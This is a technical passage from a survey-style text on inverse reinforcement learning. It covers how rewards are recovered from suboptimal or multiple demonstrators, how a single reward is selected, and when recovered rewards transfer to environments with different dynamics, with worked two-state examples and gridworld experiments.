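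They give a similar example for estimators that learn from rankings of demonstrations, but it is less convincing because the estimator receives no comparison between the best demonstrator and the mediocre ones it favours.

Their main experiment uses a deterministic 20×20 gridworld with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each take the agent from an entrance to an exit. The optimal policy takes the right action at every entrance, while a demonstrator who doesn't know a portal acts as if it weren't there. In one version, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so quality rises with k and the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. In the other, demonstrator k knows only portal k, so every demonstrator is poor, but together they cover more portals as more demonstrators are added. The observer sees 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and picks the reward in the joint set that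 maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy. The table gives the gap of the optimal policy under the chosen reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | K = 1 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quality rises | joint set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| quality rises | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| only coverage grows | joint set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| only coverage grows | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

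The second version is more interesting because no demonstrator in it knows more than one portal. But these figures describe one selected reward, while the theorems bound the worst reward in the set. All levels were 0.1, even for the optimal demonstrator, so by the dilution argument the set still contained bad rewards, which the selection rule avoided. The experiment also doesn't illustrate the simple shrinkage condition. Every demonstrator visits all of the roughly 400 cells, so α/|Z| is at most about 0.0025, far below 0.1.

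A smaller test used the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems that require a chain of one to five tool calls. Each of five demonstrators knew one of the five tools and wrote a placeholder for the others. The trained model scored the correct chain above a chain with one wrong tool name in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, worse than chance. The test measured only the scores and did not train a policy on them.

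### Who supplies the levels?

The method needs an upper bound on each demonstrator's gap, measured in the units of an unknown reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating unknown levels as tuning parameters, which the observer sets high at first and lowers while monitoring performance on validation data.

The uniform reward satisfies every inequality, so the joint set is never empty, even when the levels exclude the true reward. The observer therefore can't detect a level that is too low by checking whether the set is empty. If the observer declares 0.2 for aa instead of 0.25, the set no longer contains the reward (0, 0, 1, 0). Mixing that reward with the uniform one gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05), which has a gap of exactly 0.2, stays in the set, and ranks all policies in the same way. The levels control how strongly each ranking can appear in the set, and therefore which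 reward the observer selects when maximising a lead.

Comparisons between demonstrators can supply the missing lower limit on scale. If the observer knows that demonstrator 1 beats demonstrator 2 by at least 0.1, and that demonstrator 2 beats demonstrator 3 by at least 0.2, then returns must span at least 0.3 under every remaining reward, which rules out the heavily diluted ones. The constraints are linear, so the problem remains a linear program. The observer can also require a minimum slack on every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits, which makes policies that rely on those pairs measurably worse.

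The suboptimality levels matter less when one expert is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), by Poiani and co-authors, assumes one optimal expert and several suboptimal ones whose degree of suboptimality the observer knows. The optimal expert confines the reward to a normal cone, where every slack is at least zero, and the others add upper limits on the slacks. In the two-state example, ba outperforms aa by u(1a)/2, so if aa is at most 0.1 worse than ba, the slack at 1a is at most 0.2. The suboptimal experts can shrink the feasible set considerably, but they make estimation statistically harder because the observer must estimate every expert's behaviour. When the suboptimal experts perform close enough to the optimal one, uniform sampling is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst case.

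Minimising the gaps also avoids having to declare levels. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but act under different transition probabilities, and minimises the sum of their gaps over rewards with ℓ1 norm at most 1. If the experts maximised return alone, the zero reward would always attain the minimum. With a strictly convex regulariser, the zero reward makes only one occupancy measure optimal in each environment, so it no longer explains every expert's behaviour.

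## Which of the feasible rewards can be used in another environment?

An observer who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour can copy the policy. A reward becomes useful when the agent must act under different dynamics, for example when the demonstrations come from a simulator and the agent will work in the real world. But the normal cone describes optimality only under the original transition probabilities. Two rewards in the same cone can lead to different behaviour under other dynamics, and some rewards in the cone give no information about the expert.

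Every reward in the shaping subspace U, including zero and the constants, makes every policy optimal and so belongs to every cone. Kim and colleagues warn that a linear program with only the optimality constraints may return such a reward, depending on its objective and on how the solver breaks ties. Zero and the constants are useless in any environment, but the other rewards in U can mislead in a new one, where they may favour some policies over others.

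### Rules for choosing one reward

Ng and Russell, who worked with rewards that depend only on the state, proposed choosing the reward under which deviating from the expert's policy loses the most return. Among feasible rewards with entries between −R_max and R_max, their rule maximises the sum over states of the gap in return between the expert's action and the best alternative. They also suggested subtracting λ times the sum of the absolute rewards from this objective, which favours sparse rewards (those with few non-zero entries).

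For the expert ba in the two-state example, the gaps add up to R(2) − R(1). With R_max = 1 and λ below 1, the rule gives R = (−1, 1). With λ above 1, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the rule gives the zero reward. The rule assumes that the expert's true reward penalises mistakes heavily, but the demonstrations don't confirm this. It also can't exclude every tie, because no state-only reward can separate two actions that have the same transition probabilities in a state.

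Kim and colleagues instead choose the feasible reward that maximises the expert's lead over a baseline policy. If the baseline is the uniformly random policy and the reward must lie in the simplex, this selects (0, 0, 1, 0) in the example. The rule guarantees only that the expert beats the baseline, if any feasible reward allows it. With aa as the baseline, (0, 0, 1, 0) still maximises the lead, but so does (0, 3/4, 1/4, 0), under which ba ties with bb.

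Both rules depend only on the slack u, since the expert's lead over any policy d is u·d. The bounds on the reward's entries therefore determine v, the shaping part of the reward. If the entries may range from −1 to 1 instead of lying in the simplex, a segment of rewards ties for the largest lead over the random policy, as an earlier section showed. Up to scale and a constant, these are the rewards (0, y, 1, 0) with y between 0 and 1.

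Lazzati and Metelli sort methods by how they handle this ambiguity. Some use an arbitrary feasible reward, which may not be the right one. Others minimise the policy's largest loss over all feasible rewards in a box, which is cautious and generally hard to compute. Their own method minimises the average loss. For any weighting of the feasible rewards, the average loss of a policy with occupancy measure d is a constant minus r̄·d, where r̄ is the weighted sum of the rewards. Planning with r̄ therefore gives the policy with the lowest average loss, in the new environment and under any new constraints.

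The result depends on the weights. Equal weights on all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 favour some policies over others, because the policies' cones have unequal volumes within these bounds. Lazzati and Metelli therefore bound v and u instead of r. For a deterministic policy π, they let each v(s) range from −C₁k_π to C₁k_π and each slack on an unused action range from 0 to C₂. The map from (v, u) to r multiplies volumes by |det(I − γP_π)|, so they set k_π = |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/n), which cancels this factor and gives every deterministic policy's set of rewards the same volume.

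In these coordinates, the average is easy to find. If the expert visits every state, v averages to zero and each slack averages to C₂/2. The average reward, or centroid, is thus 0 on the expert's actions and −C₂/2 on all others. After rescaling and adding a constant, it is

1 for the actions the expert takes, and 0 for the others.

In a state the expert never visits, each of the m actions is best in an equal share of the volume, so each gets 1/m. For ba the centroid is (0, 1, 1, 0). Under such a centroid, the expert's occupancy measure is the only optimal one in the old environment.

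The centroid can also be estimated from few demonstrations, because the observer only needs to see the expert once in each state it visits. If the expert visits 36 states, and a trajectory passes through each of them with probability at least 0.1, then 66 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, v again averages to zero, and the centroid is log π_E up to scale.

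However, setting v to zero makes all states equally valuable to an optimal agent in the old environment. The centroid therefore rewards the expert's actions regardless of which states they lead to, and can't represent a goal that the expert was trying to reach.

### Why new dynamics separate equivalent rewards

Take the rewards

r = (0, 0, 1, 0) and r′ = (0, −2, 3, 4).

The two rewards differ by (0, −2, 2, 4), which is Mᵀv for v = (0, 4). In the original environment, every policy's return is therefore 1 higher under r′, and ba is the only optimal policy under both rewards. A second environment swaps the destinations of the two actions in state 2, so that a leads to state 1 and b stays, and leaves state 1 unchanged.

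Under r, the agent should take b in state 1 and a in state 2, which means switching at every step. The values satisfy

v(1) = v(2)/2 and v(2) = 1 + v(1)/2,

so v(1) = 2/3 and v(2) = 4/3. Taking b in state 2 instead would be worth only v(2)/2 = 2/3.

Under r′, the agent does best to take b in state 2 and stay there. The values are

v(2) = 4 + v(2)/2 = 8 and v(1) = −2 + v(2)/2 = 2.

Taking a in state 2 would be worth 3 + v(1)/2 = 4. The two rewards now make different actions optimal in state 2. If r is the true reward, an agent trained on r′ gets a return of 0, while the best possible return is 1/2.

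The disagreement arises because the shaping reward for a pair is v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a], and the expectation is taken over the old environment's transitions. With v = (0, 4), an action in state 2 should earn 2 if it stays and 4 if it leaves. After the swap, b stays in state 2 but still earns 4. In the new environment, the shaping reward should be (0, −2, 4, 2). The old one, (0, −2, 2, 4), is no longer neutral and by itself makes staying in state 2 the unique optimum.

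Storing the bonus as a function γφ(s′) − φ(s) of the transition avoids this problem. But the old environment then doesn't determine the rewards of transitions that are impossible in it, and some of these may be possible in the new one.

The three rules' choices also transfer differently. The next table shows the optimal behaviour under each choice once the destinations of a and b are swapped in one state.

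| Rule | Reward chosen for ba | Swap in state 2 | Swap in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest sum of gaps, state-only | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | goes to state 2 and stays | goes to state 2 and stays |
| centroid | (0, 1, 1, 0) | switches at every step | stays wherever it starts |
| largest lead over the random policy, simplex | (0, 0, 1, 0) | switches at every step | goes to state 2 and stays |

All three rewards make ba the unique optimum in the original environment. Under the state-only reward, the expert wanted to be in state 2, whereas under the centroid, the expert wanted to take particular actions. The expert's behaviour in the original environment fits both interpretations equally well.

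The centroid shows the same tendency in Lazzati and Metelli's simulations. They used a 10×10 grid and, in the new environment, reversed the effect of every movement action, so that "left" moved the agent right. The policy trained on the centroid repeated the expert's actions as far as it could. It closely resembled a policy chosen to match the expert's state-action frequencies, except that it weighted all visited states equally. If the expert was trying to reach a particular place, repeating its actions would be the wrong way to generalise.

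### When is transfer exact?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define generalisation by requiring all the rewards an observer might recover to produce the same optimal occupancy measure, for every set of transition probabilities and every constraint threshold under consideration. They assume that

- the expert's regulariser is strictly convex, and its gradient is unbounded at the boundary of D, as it is for entropy
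- the true reward r_E is in the observer's reward class
- some occupancy measure lies in the relative interior of the permitted set.

They then prove that the recovered rewards generalise to all transition probabilities in a neighbourhood of the original ones, and to all constraint thresholds, if and only if every recovered reward equals r_E plus a constant. Recovery up to shaping isn't enough, however small the neighbourhood is.

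Adding a constant to a reward changes no policy ranking in any environment, which proves one direction. For the other direction, we loosen the safety limits until none of them is active. Under transition probabilities P, a recovered reward then produces the same behaviour as r_E only if the two rewards differ by a member of U_P, the shaping subspace for P. This must hold for every P in the neighbourhood, so the difference lies in all of these subspaces.

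The last step is to find two nearby environments whose shaping subspaces share only the constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first construct such a pair without requiring it to be nearby. They then start from the original transition probabilities and move a fraction τ of the way towards each member of the pair. The resulting shaping subspaces share only the constants whenever a certain determinant, which is a polynomial in τ, is non-zero. It is non-zero at τ = 1, so it has finitely many roots, and τ can be chosen arbitrarily small without being one of them.

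If the observer allows every reward vector and there are at least two states, the recovered set contains r_E + U, which has n dimensions. A single expert therefore can't provide exact transfer of this kind.

The constraint thresholds matter even when the dynamics can't change. In the earlier one-state example with an active limit on action 2, reward gaps of 1.10 and 2 both explain the expert's behaviour. Without the limit, the expert would still take action 2 with probability 75% if the gap were 1.10, but with probability 88% if it were 2.

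A smaller reward class can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the observer considers only rewards Φw, where the columns of Φ are known features and w is a vector of weights. Let Ψ be the matrix whose columns are the safety costs. Under the theorem's assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that r_E is the only feasible reward in the class if

rank [Φ, Mᵀ, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank [Mᵀ, Ψ].

The condition means that no non-zero combination of features is also a combination of shaping rewards and safety costs. Any feasible reward in the class differs from r_E by a vector that is both kinds of combination, so the reward must equal r_E. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations.

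In the two-state example without safety constraints, state-only rewards have the features (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their sum is a constant, which belongs to U, so the combined rank is 3 instead of the required 4. Dropping the first feature fixes the reward of state 1 at zero, and the rank condition then holds. This removes only a constant, so state-only rewards transfer here even if the feature is kept. But the true reward must also be state-only. If it is (0, 0, 1, 0), which depends on the action, no state-only reward explains an entropy-regularised expert exactly.

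### Experts in several environments

The observer can also keep the full reward class and watch experts who have the same reward but act under different dynamics. (Several demonstrators in one environment can't remove shaping, which is neutral for all of them.) If the experts are entropy-regularised, each environment k confines the reward to the translate r_E + U_k. Two of them together leave

r_E + (U₀ ∩ U₁).

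Both subspaces contain the constants. They share nothing else exactly when

rank [M₀ᵀ, M₁ᵀ] = 2n − 1,

a condition that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit to Rolland and co-authors (2022). According to them, that work and the 2021 paper by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found in experiments that randomly generated pairs of transition probabilities always satisfied it. They then proved that the pairs that satisfy it are dense, so there is one arbitrarily close to any given pair.

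The original two-state environment and the one with the actions swapped in state 2 satisfy the condition. Their shaping rewards are

(v(1)/2, v(1) − v(2)/2, v(2)/2, v(2) − v(1)/2)

and

(v(1)/2, v(1) − v(2)/2, v(2) − v(1)/2, v(2)/2).

A vector with both forms must have the same v in each, because the first two entries determine v. The last two entries then require v(1) = v(2), so only constant vectors have both forms.

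Suppose the first expert is the entropy-regularised expert from the earlier example, with true reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and temperature 1. In the second environment, an expert with the same reward and temperature takes b in state 1 with probability 0.569 and a in state 2 with probability 0.673. The only rewards that explain both policies are those of the form (c, c, 1 + c, c), for any constant c.

Experts who maximise return alone provide less information, because the observer intersects cones instead of translates. The second expert switches at every step, and its cone is

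3r(1a) ≤ 2r(1b) + r(2a) and 3r(2b) ≤ r(1b) + 2r(2a).

The reward r′ = (0, −2, 3, 4) violates both inequalities, so it is not feasible for the second expert. The lineality space of the intersection is U₀ ∩ U₁, so only constants can now be added or subtracted without leaving the intersection. But the intersection still has four dimensions, because the true reward satisfies all four inequalities strictly, and it still contains the zero reward.

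The remaining rewards can still lead to different behaviour in another environment. The centroid (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfies all four inequalities, but in a third environment, where the destinations are swapped in state 1 instead, it makes the agent stay in state 1, while the true reward makes the agent leave. The rank condition therefore doesn't guarantee transfer for unregularised experts. Observing an expert in this third environment would add the inequality 2r(1b) ≤ r(1a) + r(2a), which excludes the centroid.

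### Transfer with small errors

With finite data, an observer can at best find a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a recovered reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward has a regularised return within ε of the optimum under the true reward. The paper shows that the rank condition is too weak to guarantee this kind of transfer from finite data.

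Its counterexample has a good state with reward 1, a bad state with reward 0, and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by β. The rank condition holds for every β > 0, but the negative of the true reward still makes the first expert exactly optimal and, if β is small, the second expert nearly optimal. The first expert is exactly optimal because actions in the first environment don't affect the next state, so every state-only reward is in U.

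In a third environment, the agent can never leave the good state, and in the bad state it can choose between staying and moving to the good one. An agent trained on the negated reward mostly stays in the bad state. This costs it about 4.81 in total discounted return, out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for the third environment puts the choice in the good state, which would give a loss of only about 1.1. This is presumably a slip.)

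The second principal angle between the two shaping subspaces, θ₂, shows how close the rank condition is to failing. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is positive.

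After removing constants, the remaining direction is (1, 3, −1, −3) for the original two-state environment and (1, 3, −3, −1) for the version with the swap in state 2. The cosine of the angle between them is 16/20, so θ₂ is about 37°. In the counterexample with β = 0.01, θ₂ is only 0.37°.

If the gap of each of two experts under the recovered reward is at most ε̂, that reward is ε-transferable to every possible environment with

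ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are positive constants that depend on the regulariser and the problem. The proof first shows that a small gap in environment k places the recovered reward within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one, up to shaping in that environment. This gives two strips around the true reward, one for each environment. The narrower the angle between the strips, the longer the region where they overlap, so the distance between the two rewards, up to a constant, can be as large as √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2). Finally, the loss in any new environment is at most the square of this distance divided by 2η.

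The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 10 for the pair of two-state environments and almost 100,000 for the counterexample at β = 0.01. The other constants are also large, so with entropy at temperature 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's explicit bound for the two-state pair is about 9 million times ε̂. The bound grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ) under Shannon entropy but only polynomially under a version of Tsallis entropy. These are worst-case guarantees, and the paper leaves open how far they can be improved.

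A single expert can also provide approximate transfer to similar environments, although exact transfer is impossible. The loss in a new environment is then at most

(2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max },

where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the class and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new shaping subspaces. This angle is small if the transition probabilities are close. So an observer with one expert needs the new environment to resemble the old one, while an observer with two experts benefits if their environments are very different from each other.

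The proofs rely on a regulariser with an unbounded gradient at the boundary. Without it, two rewards that are close up to shaping still lead to similar returns, but a small gap no longer implies that the recovered reward is close to the true one. According to the paper, similar guarantees for unregularised experts will therefore probably be difficult to prove without a smaller reward class or further assumptions about the feasible sets.

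Its experiments use a gridworld in which wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The observer saw between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each, and the recovered reward was then tested in a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions permuted. Stronger wind made the experts' environments differ more and increased θ₂. As the theorem predicts, this brought the recovered reward closer to the true one and made it transfer better to both test environments.
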